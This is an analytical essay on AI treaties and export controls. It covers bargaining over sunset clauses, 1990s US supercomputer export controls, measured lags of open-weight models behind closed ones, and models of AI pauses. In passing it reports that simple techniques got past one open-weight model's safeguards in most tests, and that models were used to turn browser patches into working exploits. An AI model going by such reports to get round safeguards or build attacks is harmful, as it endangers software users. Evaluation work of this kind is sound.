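How much the incumbent loses from this sunset depends on how the capability would have spread. If the follower would have been the only other state to develop it, the follower's promise preserves the incumbent's exclusivity. When that exclusivity is worth 10 a year, the incumbent loses up to 60 if the promise expires after five years. If an open-weight release has given the capability to everybody, one more state's restraint is worth much less. If it is worth 1 a year, the incumbent loses 6 from the sunset, while the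 follower still gains 60. The idea that incumbents can promise an end date while giving up little, and get something for it, works best when the follower has promised to abstain and the capability spreads through third parties.

### When the two sides expect different things

So far both sides have expected the same diffusion rate, but they may disagree. If the incumbent expects a rate of 0.5 and the follower expects 0.1, then under the supply restriction with its five-year sunset, the incumbent expects to lose less than 1 by making the promise, while the follower values it at 18. The follower should be willing to give up as much as 18 of other inducements to get it, and any trade between those two values leaves both sides satisfied when they sign. If the follower's forecast turns out to be the wrong one, it has given up inducements for something it would soon have had anyway.

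In the reverse case, the incumbent expects slow diffusion and the follower expects fast diffusion. The incumbent would lose 18 by making the promise and the follower would gain less than 1, so they can't agree on terms for it. The incumbent has to offer something else, and it may mistake the follower's lack of interest for a bluff.

A bargain that rests on the follower's pessimism is fragile, because the incumbent's willingness to make the promise reveals what it knows. The follower does not know how well the incumbent's laboratories guard their models, whether its companies plan to publish weights, or which export licences it is about to grant. Suppose that the incumbent knows the true rate and the follower thinks 0.1 and 0.5 equally likely. On average the promise is worth 9.6 to the follower, so it offers to forgo 9 of other inducements in return. An incumbent that knows the rate is 0.1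 refuses, because it would lose 18 by making the promise. An incumbent that knows the rate is 0.5 accepts, so the follower learns from the acceptance that it has given up too much. A follower that foresees this will forgo less than 1, so the incumbent's secret forecast makes the promise nearly useless as a substitute for other inducements. Muthoo's house buyer, who cannot observe the quality of the house, is in the same position.

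The trade can still work in two cases. In the first, both sides have the same evidence but read it differently, so the follower learns nothing new from the offer. In the second, the incumbent has another reason to want the restriction gone, such as companies at home that want to sell, so its offer does not prove that it expects fast diffusion.

The formulas also show how much a follower can gain by exaggerating its progress. Under a five-year abstention commitment, a follower that expects a rate of 0.1 needs only 8, but if it can convince the incumbent that it expects 0.5, it can ask for 24. Under a supply restriction, the same exaggeration lets it dismiss a sunset as worthless and ask for money or security guarantees instead. It does best to exaggerate the progress of its own laboratories, because if it claims that everybody will soon have the capability, the incumbent has little reason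 to pay for one follower's restraint.

A follower that wants a supply restriction lifted because it expects a long wait cannot bargain hard for an early end date while boasting that it hardly needs one. Incumbents should therefore give more weight to demonstrations, such as a working chip or a model that outsiders can test, than to forecasts by anyone who profits from the answer. American export policy in the 1990s shows how wrong such forecasts can be.

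### Supercomputers in the 1990s

For most of the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom, which lasted from 1949 to 1994. In 1984 the United States and Japan, then the two main makers of supercomputers, also agreed to coordinate sales to other countries. By the 1990s American exporters needed a licence to sell computers above a set speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), to many destinations. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a study for the US Congress, list the thresholds:

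| Date announced | Fastest computer allowed without a licence (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

From 1996 the figures apply to "tier 3", a group of around fifty countries that included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Until 2000 they covered only civilian buyers there, and military buyers faced lower limits. Over the decade the threshold doubled about once a year. In 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so within eight years ordinary office machines had reached the 1996 limit.

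Washington justified the increases by pointing to diffusion. In 1999 the Clinton administration conceded that computers in the newly released range had significant military uses. It argued that they were too widely available to control, according to *Export Controls* (1999), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office. In January 2001 Clinton supported ending the controls altogether, but a 1997 law still required them.

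The value of any sunset depends on the speed of diffusion, and these increases show that an incumbent judged that speed badly, expecting diffusion too soon. They cannot show what a follower would concede in return for a sunset, because no foreign government bargained for them.

The 1996 thresholds rested largely on a Stanford University study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments, which forecast that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be widely available and uncontrollable by 1997. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found no empirical evidence or analysis behind this forecast. American suppliers had few foreign competitors. Two of the three Japanese ones said they had sold nothing to tier 3 countries, and only a German company was known to have done so. Japan, Germany and Britain had controls similar to the American ones. GAO concluded that tier 3 countries could not readily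 buy machines above even 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions.

The forecast behind the 2002 increase was less accurate. In December 2001 the Bush administration told Congress that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which approach 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available early the next year, and it named ten companies as producers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that when auditors contacted the companies, only Unisys was making such a server in May 2002. The others planned to start in 2003 or later, or had no such plans. The proposal had begun with a letter from a coalition of computer exporters. Industry representatives had told officials that these servers would flood the market and that foreign competitors would capture it if the threshold stayed where it was.

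In this case the exporters, rather than the followers, exaggerated the speed of diffusion, but their motive was the same. A forecast of fast diffusion made the restriction look pointless, and the exporters profited from its removal.

The releases were also worth something to the countries that received them. According to GAO, the range released in 2002 covered computers that countries of concern had found difficult to build themselves. Between November 1997 and August 1999, the United States approved the export of 4,092 high-performance computers to tier 3 countries, 1,924 of them to China. A 1998 Energy Department study concluded that, of the programmes it examined, China's nuclear weapons programme had the most to gain from such machines, especially if a treaty banned nuclear tests. In the formula's terms, Washington believed q was high, so it thought it was giving away almost nothing.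 For single powerful machines, the true q seems to have been lower.

A good counterargument is that buyers no longer needed a single fast machine. By 1999 people were linking ordinary computers into clusters with combined speeds of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, well above the 28,000 threshold that Clinton set the following year. India, a tier 3 country, also had clusters. Analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, quoted in GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), wrote that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security". GAO agreed that controls on individual machines had become ineffective.

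But officials at the Los Alamos laboratory pointed out that clusters were harder to run than to build, because without the right software, people had to schedule hundreds of separate problems by hand. In October 2001 the Defense Department concluded that a cluster did not match a single high-performance computer. The State Department thought clusters had made the controls futile. Both could have had a point. If a cluster gave a buyer 70 percent of what it wanted from a supercomputer, diffusion had already happened, but the release was still valuable, as in the earlier calculation with an imperfect substitute.

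### The foreign availability rule

American law already had a test for when diffusion had made a control pointless. The *Export Administration Act of 1979*, as later amended, required the Secretary of Commerce to keep checking whether countries under national security controls could get similar goods from outside the United States. If they could get enough goods of comparable quality to make a licence requirement ineffective, the Secretary could no longer require a licence.

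The President could temporarily override this on national security grounds, but then had to negotiate with the supplying countries to cut off the foreign source. If the talks had not succeeded after six months, the licence requirement lapsed, unless the President certified to Congress that they were progressing, which extended the requirement by twelve months.

The Act also favoured release in other ways. When an exporter claimed in writing, with reasonable evidence, that foreign goods were available, the Secretary had to accept the claim unless reliable evidence contradicted it. If the department missed its deadline for publishing an answer, it could no longer require a licence for those goods. Most controls that the United States imposed alone expired after six months unless the government renewed them. The department could also raise performance thresholds every year by regulation, which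 in effect gave the controls on each level of performance their own end date.

A rule like this ends a restriction when a condition is met, not on a set date. By design, it offers a follower almost no inducement, because it lifts the restriction only once the follower can get the same goods elsewhere. The follower may gain a lower price or a second supplier, but the main beneficiaries were American exporters, who would otherwise have lost sales to foreign rivals for no gain in security.

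Yet the government did not apply the formal test when it raised the computer thresholds. The law did not require the President to analyse foreign availability before revising controls. In 2002 Commerce officials told the auditors that they had not done such a study because industry had made its case informally.

The 1979 Act expired in August 1994, and Clinton kept its provisions in force by executive order. Congress repealed most of what remained through the *Export Control Reform Act of 2018*. The newer law still includes the observation that unilateral controls are generally less effective on items that are widely available abroad. It also requires a process for assessing foreign availability, with "a mechanism to address that disparity" (US Code, *War and National Defense*). That wording does not specify the mechanism or require anyone to drop the control.

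The detailed procedure remains in a regulation of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that handles export licences. In May 2026 BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* still cited the 1979 Act as its authority and let the President override a finding of foreign availability. An American administration therefore has considerable freedom to keep a control despite foreign competition, and a foreign government would be unwise to treat the rule as a promise.

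The same kind of clause would be worth far more to a follower if it were part of an abstention commitment. An AI agreement could release a follower from its promise not to train large models once comparable models were available to other states in sufficient quantity. The follower would no longer risk being the only state without the capability, and the incumbents would lose little. The two sides would not need to agree on a forecast, but they would need to agree on who decides which models are comparable. The Itanium episode is a reason not to leave that decision to anyone who gains from the answer.

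## How long would a state outside an agreement expect to wait?

Applying the joining condition requires an estimate of the expected wait, and the best available one comes from open-weight models. A state with enough computers does not have to wait longer for a given level of AI than these models take to reach it. In estimates from 2025 and 2026, they are two to ten months behind the best closed models, which users can access only through the developer's service. Much of that range comes from differences in what people measured.

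### Measured lags

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines each model's results on many tests into one score. In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models had lagged by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. In May 2026 it put the lag since January at four months.

For its May estimate, Epoch took the best open-weight model available on each day and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times on resampled test results and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. This rule favours open-weight models, and requiring a strictly higher score raises the estimated lag from four months to six. The October estimate averaged over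 score levels instead of days, so the difference between the two estimates is weak evidence that the gap widened.

The newest figures, from 3 December 2026, are in Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which counts the days between each open-weight release and the release of the first publicly available closed model to score at least as high on an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, and the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

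In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on another Artificial Analysis index and forecast that the gap would close completely on that same day. Dborin did not trust the result, because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months.

A treaty is more likely to target skill at cyberattacks than general ability. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to seven months on this skill. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI gives the simulated attacks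 less weight because it has fewer of them. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is AISI's American counterpart. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also matched the model's cyber skills with those of a closed model from February, but matched its overall abilities with those of one from December 2025, a lag of six months. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, CAISI estimated an overall lag of eight months, while AISI found a lag of five months on its short cyber tasks.

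In October 2026 Epoch estimated a lag of six to seven months behind closed models in cyber skills. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, between closed models from March (157) and April (162), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

### Why secret tests give longer lags

A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on the eight private ones. It set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each threshold.

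Developers can tune a model to public test questions, or the questions can slip into its training data. Both raise its score more than they improve its general ability. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspected such tuning in Moonshot's Kimi K3, which had excellent scores but was brittle in use. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit the same explanation. On a public test of fixing software bugs, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent. On an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 42 and 78 percent.

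Part of the difference may come from faulty hosting. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through other hosting companies, and set-up errors there can lower the scores. But CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first checked that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published results, so hosting errors probably do not explain CAISI's figures. The lag on private tests is probably the better guide for governments, because a ministry or an army would use a model on its own problems, which no developer has tuned it for.

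### A fixed level and a moving frontier

All these lags measure how long an open-weight model took to match an earlier closed model. A government deciding whether to sign wants to know how long it will take an open-weight model to match today's best closed model. That could take longer if the best closed models have just improved sharply.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. AISI cautioned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat that jump. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. On ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, Z.ai reported a score of 54 for GLM-5.3 and 24 for GLM-5.2, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German news report. CAISI had measured 57 for Mythos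 Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, concluded that models with similar abilities had arrived about five months after the announcement. In October, GLM-5.3 was still five points behind Mythos Preview on Epoch's cyber index. The wait for a model at Mythos Preview's level was therefore about five months by Anthropic's assessment and more than six by Epoch's index.

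By October, however, the best closed models scored 171 on the same index. A state that had downloaded GLM-5.3 had a model roughly level with the spring frontier but 11 points behind the autumn one. The wait to catch up can last as long as the leaders keep advancing.

Figures in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) show how the two waits differ. They track the longest tasks, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that models complete with a 50% success rate. Open-weight models trail closed models by about 4.4 months, and the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long. When the best closed model manages 12-hour tasks, the best open-weight model manages tasks of about 7 hours. If the lag and the doubling time stayed the same for a year, those lengths would grow to 54 and 31 hours. The lag would still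 be 4.4 months, but the gap in task length would have grown from 5 hours to 23.

If the length of tasks that closed models can complete doubled every three months, a 4.4-month lead would let them complete tasks 2.8 times as long as the models behind them could. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz made this point about Moonshot's July model in *On Kimi K3*, writing that it was fewer months behind than before, "but the months are denser now". Mowshowitz guessed that the lag was six months.

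Followers could in principle catch up with the leaders. Mozilla also estimates that the length of tasks open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, and at that rate they would catch up with closed models in about eleven months. According to Epoch, they did so briefly in 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 matched the best closed model until OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Dborin's trend line also projected a gap of zero, but the actual gap was 93 days. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap had been growing since January 2025. A follower that relies on copying and downloads has to wait for the leaders to make something first, so it can catch up only if the leaders slow down or it does its own research.

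Which wait matters depends on what a treaty restricts:

- A ban on AI that can carry out cyberattacks above a certain skill level concerns a fixed level. The follower's wait is the measured lag, corrected for the factors discussed below.
- A rule that withholds the newest models or the best chips concerns a moving frontier. The follower may get last year's version from others while remaining as far behind as before.
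- A ceiling on training, such as the 10²⁴ FLOP in the MIRI draft, fixes an amount of computation. For using models trained above it, the wait is already over. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained V4 Pro, which anyone has been able to download since April 2026, with about 10²⁵ FLOP. For drawing level, the ceiling would shorten the wait, because incumbents would have to stop too, and a capable state outside the agreement could overtake them.

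### What the lag leaves out

Published lags are measured from a closed model's release, but the developer has the model earlier. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch gives this as one reason its estimate may be too low. For example, Amazon's Ergo trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, by 177 days. Mythos Preview had appeared about two months before Fable 5. If Mythos Preview would have scored as high as Fable 5, Ergo was about eight months behind instead of six.

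A state also needs hardware to run a model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Even at half a byte they would need 18, more than the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, according to KIberblick, which is beyond an ordinary computer. Smaller models catch up later, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that those small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year.

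A little hardware is enough for some purposes. Epoch used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the closed models it was compared with. A state that wants a few attacks can therefore act soon after the weights appear. But it would need data centres before it could give millions of people access to such a model or run thousands of copies for research.

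The capability may also be less useful by the time it arrives. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A state with GLM-5.3 could no longer use the flaws they fixed, although the Firefox result limits this argument, because a fix protects people only once they install it. In an arms race, a state might also gain little from an older model if its rivals already have a better one.

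Access to second-best models keeps more of its value for ordinary economic uses. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast, whereas almost nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for such work in early 2025. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that AI researchers were still using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release because it was fast and simple. But when Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, the open-weight ones struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

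For several reasons, staying outside an agreement is better for a state than the lag suggests. Once a state has downloaded a model, nobody else can withdraw or change it, as a foreign company can with a service. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimated open-weight models because it did not tune the models for the tasks. CAISI measured the cyber skills of closed models with some safeguards switched off, but the public versions block much of this work. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. An open-weight model can therefore be more useful than a stronger closed one to a state that wants to attack. A state whose own companies build open-weight models need not wait for the models to be published. Z.ai, for example, presented GLM-5.3 two weeks before it released the weights.

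### From a lag to a value of D

Epoch's cyber estimate is the most suitable to convert because it concerns a fixed level of a capability that a treaty might restrict. Its midpoint of six and a half months gives D = 0.54 years. With the earlier invented numbers (A = 100, r = 10 percent, and no sanctions or security benefits), a follower would need 100 × (e^(−0.054) − e^(−1)) = 58 to abstain for ten years. The table compares this with other waits.

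| Expected wait outside | Sunset after 1 year | Sunset after 5 years | Sunset after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Raschka, general ability) | 7 | 37 | 61 |
| 6.5 months (Epoch, cyber) | 4 | 34 | 58 |
| 10 months (top of the range on private tests) | 2 | 31 | 55 |
| 2 years (a state that must first obtain chips) | 0 | 21 | 45 |

Negotiators could easily disagree about the lag and each cite a genuine measurement. Until Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, American policymakers took comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A Chinese negotiator could now cite Raschka's three months. In a ten-year agreement, the difference between three months and ten changes the minimum inducement by only 6. The dispute would matter in a one-year agreement, where the same difference changes the minimum from 7 to under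 2. Hardware makes a larger difference over ten years, since a state that must spend two years obtaining chips needs a minimum inducement of 45. The two-year figure is an assumption, because the real wait depends on what exporters allow.

The value of second-best access matters even more. Suppose 60 of the 100 comes from using the capability at all, and 40 from being level with the best. A follower that expects to stay behind the frontier would never get the 40 outside the agreement, so it loses only 60 × 0.58, or about 35, by abstaining for ten years. Using the capability at all would account for most of the value to a government that wants AI for its hospitals, but less than half to one that fears a neighbour's army.

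The value of an end date on a supply restriction depends on the same split. If diffusion arrives at random after an average of 6.5 months, its yearly rate is about 1.85, so a promise to release a fixed level of capability after five years is worth practically nothing, and a promise to release it after six months is worth only about 2. If the restriction withholds whatever is newest, and diffusion never brings the follower level, a five-year end date is worth 61 percent of the 40, or about 24. That holds only if lifting the restriction would put the follower level with the incumbent, whereas permission to buy chips would just let it start catching up.

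## Can the leading states take that expectation away?

The lags in the previous section come from a period in which the leaders kept advancing and some developers kept publishing their weights. Governments could change both. The leaders could agree to stop advancing or try to slow the follower down, or the countries that supply open-weight models could withhold them. Any of these would lengthen the wait that a state outside an agreement expects, and so reduce what it can ask for in return for signing.

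### When the leaders stop, there is less to copy

In Gan's model of a pause, the follower's capability grows each month by

a·e^(γt)·φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ·max(F − F_B, 0).

F is the leader's capability and F_B the follower's, on a scale where 0 is AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and 1 is AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first term is the follower's own research, which starts at speed a. It accelerates at rate γ as the follower gets more computing power, and also through φ, the productivity of research, because better AI helps with research. The second term is diffusion, which closes a fixed fraction δ of the gap to the leader each month.

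Gan fitted a and δ to two figures from the AI Futures Project, which put a follower six months behind the leader and twelve months from catching up if the leader stopped. The fit gives a δ of 10.6 percent a month and the 81 percent share of initial progress from diffusion mentioned earlier.

The follower needs twelve months to close a six-month gap because diffusion slows as the gap shrinks. In a simpler version where research speeds stay constant and the gap is 100 points, a follower that has kept pace six months behind gains 16.7 points a month, about 13.3 from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. Once the leader stops, the follower's own research still adds 3.4 points a month, but diffusion adds only 6.6 when half the gap remains and 1.3 when a tenth remains. The first half of the gap therefore takes a little under four months to close and the second half about eight. Gan's formula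 for the total time is ln(1 + δG/a)/δ, where G is the gap when the leader stops.

A halt makes the most difference to capabilities that nobody has yet. Suppose a follower wants to reach a level 100 points above the leader's present one. If the leader keeps going, the follower gets there in twelve months, still six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower needs twelve months to reach the leader's present level and another 29 to cover the remaining 100 points alone, or about 41 months. With the invented numbers from earlier sections, the inducement it needs for a ten-year promise to abstain falls from 54 to 34. Gan does not make this calculation, which assumes constant speeds and therefore exaggerates the effect. If research capacity doubles every year for both countries, as Gan assumes, the follower waits about 10 months if the leader continues and 22 if it stops, and the inducement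 falls only from 55 to 47.

The effect also depends on everyone the follower copies from stopping. If Washington paused alone, third states could go on copying Chinese laboratories.

A follower would find it hard to overtake a paused leader permanently. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's full speed at the same capability and date. If the leader paused for 36 months and the follower raced throughout, the follower would pass the leader's frozen capability and then have nobody to copy. The leader would restart on schedule and still reach the top of the scale first, in month 39.6.

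### A pause gets harder to hold

A pause on research does not stop the growth of computing power, which Gan assumes doubles every six months. A follower that signed, froze its research and later resumed it in secret would have more computing power than when it signed. It would need 12 months to catch the frozen leader if it resumed at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it resumed after a year and 5.7 months after two years. Its alternative to the agreement therefore improves while it complies, even though the visible gap stays the same.

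Gan uses these times to work out how long a pause could last. In the example, a country gets 2.5 if both sides comply and 3.2 if it breaks out and the other side doesn't find out in time. If the other side does find out in time, it resumes too, and the country gets 1.0 from the race that follows. Complying is the better choice only if the chance of timely detection is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

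With twelve months to detect a breakout, inspectors can reach 32 percent with monitoring that reduces each country's payoff by 0.86. That leaves 1.64, compared with 1.0 from racing. After two years, inspectors have 5.7 months, and the monitoring needed to reach 32 percent reduces the payoff by 1.80. That leaves 0.70, so both countries would rather race. The two options are equally good when inspectors have 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9.

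Better terms can make cooperation last longer. In Gan's simulation, if the agreement also commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader does, and inspectors verify it, the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause falls by about a third. Cooperation is then worth 2.6 instead of 2.5 and lasts until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling the cost prevents the agreement from starting.

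The dates come from assumed inputs. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and describes the dates as conditional boundaries, not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. Changing the inputs moves the dates a lot. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, month 18.9 becomes month 10.9. The example also gives the two governments lower estimates of risk than the scenario it is based on, which puts the probability of catastrophe in a full-speed race at 80 percent. With the scenario's risks, the leader would at first be too afraid of a race to respond to a breakout, and cooperation would hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

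A more robust result is that a follower that relies on copying is easier to keep in a pause than one that does its own research. Gan kept the six-month lag but shifted part of the follower's progress from diffusion to its own laboratories. When diffusion's share fell from 81 to 41 percent, the time to catch the leader dropped from 12.0 to 7.6 months, and cooperation lasted only to month 2.5. With no diffusion, cooperation never started. If these patterns hold, a joint American and Chinese pause would take away most of the AI progress that a country without large laboratories can expect. It would do much less to a country that could continue alone, and the United States and China would each see the other as such a country.

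### Stretching the lead

The leader could try to widen its lead instead of stopping. Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on Joe Biden's National Security Council, argues for this in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. He says China will not accept serious limits as long as it believes it can catch up and does not fear the consequences of cheating. At the first official dialogue on AI, in 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls on chips. McGuire also cites Chinese military strategists who describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages.

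McGuire sees three ways to change this. Washington could relax its controls, let China catch up and hope that it keeps its word. It could wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis to frighten both sides. McGuire prefers the third option, which is to close the loopholes in US export controls and extend the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. McGuire argues that if China saw a wide and growing gap, it would want limits on American AI, even modest ones, and would be more likely to comply because it would fear that the United States would detect violations and retaliate. Meanwhile, McGuire thinks the talks should cover safety and leave out export controls.

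In the joining condition, a longer lead matters mainly for short agreements. To abstain for ten years, a follower needs an inducement of 57 if it expects to wait eight months for the capability, 49 if it expects to wait eighteen, and 45 if it expects to wait twenty-four. For a one-year promise, the inducement falls from 3 to nothing. But these figures treat the capability as fixed, and McGuire is concerned with a moving frontier. Suppose, as before, that 40 of the capability's value of 100 comes from being level with the best. A follower that expects to draw level in two years loses about 18 of that 40 by abstaining for ten years, while one that has given up hope of drawing level loses none. McGuire's strategy therefore depends on persuading Beijing that it will not draw level.

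Controls on chips alone might not stretch the lead that far. In Gan's model, when a follower keeps pace with a moving leader, its lag in months equals diffusion's share of its progress divided by δ. If the lag is eight months and the share is 80 percent, δ is 0.1. Cutting off the follower's own research completely would raise the lag to only 10 months. If the follower's research were untouched, the leader would have to cut δ by 56 percent to reach a lag of eighteen months, and by two thirds to reach twenty-four.

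Gan's simulations of a leader that stops advancing support the same conclusion. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, or cutting its research speed by a quarter, adds 1.3 to 1.5 months to its catch-up time, while halving diffusion adds 2.9. If Gan is right about the importance of diffusion, secrecy about methods and weights would delay a follower more than chip controls would. But if diffusion supplied only 40 percent of China's progress, stopping China's own research would lengthen its lag to 20 months, which is within McGuire's range. Chips may also limit how fast a country can use what it copies, in which case controls would slow diffusion too, but nobody has measured how large that effect is.

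Several objections apply whatever the size of the effect.

According to McGuire, Chinese companies get around the current controls by buying some American chips legally, renting others in foreign data centres, smuggling them through third countries, or making their own with American equipment. McGuire regards these gaps as a policy choice, and Washington has begun to close the rental gap. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese firms can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chip rules do not stop what McGuire calls distillation attacks, in which a developer trains its own model to reproduce the abilities of an American one.

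**Domestic substitutes.** The same report quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, as saying that China had ordered few of the H200, the best Nvidia chip it may buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own. Bessent thought China was "probably many years behind". McGuire estimates that China will make only about 2 percent of the AI computing power of American firms this year. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May that China had 5 percent of American computing power, which put it two years behind, and that it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang 2026) reports these figures and adds that published weights let Chinese chipmakers tune their products to popular models. The figures support McGuire's view that controls hurt now, but the effect might not last, since a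 country that stops buying American chips has no reason to fear losing them.

China Books Review's *Before parity*, an essay from the same spring, predicts that China would see tighter chip controls as a breach of the truce that Trump and Xi reached in Busan in October 2025. It also warns that the further behind China thinks it is, the more reason it has to sabotage American AI. It disagrees with McGuire on the central question, because it expects no credible talks about control until Beijing has comparable capabilities, as happened with the Soviet Union and nuclear weapons. Both could be partly right, since a laggard has a strong interest in limits on the leader but may refuse to accept limits that lock in its own inferiority.

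A lead measured in months can grow by at most one month per month, even if the follower makes no progress. Extending it from eight months to eighteen would take at least ten months, and extending it to twenty-four would take at least sixteen. McGuire writes that the hacking ability of AI models doubles every four months. At that rate, it would grow sixteenfold in those sixteen months, with no limits in place.

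In Gan's game, a wider lead gives inspectors more time to notice cheating, which helps an agreement last. But a follower that expects to lose the race also gains less from cooperating, because its share of control is smaller whether or not it cooperates. When the leader's share of control from a contested race rises from 50 to 60 percent, the last month in which cooperation holds falls from 18.9 to 2.9.

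### China's draft export controls

How long most countries wait for AI depends less on the race between the United States and China than on who publishes model weights. Cheung and Wang report that in 2025 people downloaded more Chinese open models than American ones for the first time, and that Chinese models spread quickly in Africa and Latin America. Singapore's national AI programme built a model on Alibaba's Qwen. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which promises to narrow the AI gap between rich and poor countries.

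That same month, Chinese officials were discussing limits. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites a Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring the models' public release. In May, the legal scholar Chen Bing had proposed three tiers of regulation to a roundtable at China's Supreme People's Court. Developers would register ordinary open-source technology with the authorities, submit frontier technology to export controls and a security review, and generally keep the most sensitive technology closed.

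On 16 October the ministry published a draft revision of its catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. It adds 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in a state-run newspaper, and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) give the main terms:

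| Treatment in the draft | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Export prohibited | Core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data; AI agents that serve critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work |
| Licence required | Among others, important large models and design technology for stacked AI chips |
| Simplified licence | Exports of open-source technology; Chinese companies running their own computing centres abroad |
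| Outside the controls | Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers; foreign customers' use of models through websites, apps and programming interfaces |

The controls also cover installing a model abroad if it contains restricted technology. The ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, for example by systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. It also said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that the revision did not target any country.

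The ministry took comments until 15 November, but exporters had to register certain transfers from the day the draft appeared, pending the final rules. Top models continued to come out during the consultation, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the company published on 4 November.

### What third states can still count on

A country that already has the weights of a Chinese model keeps them, and the draft exempts technology that is already public. A third state with the necessary computers would therefore still expect no wait for any capability that a published model already has.

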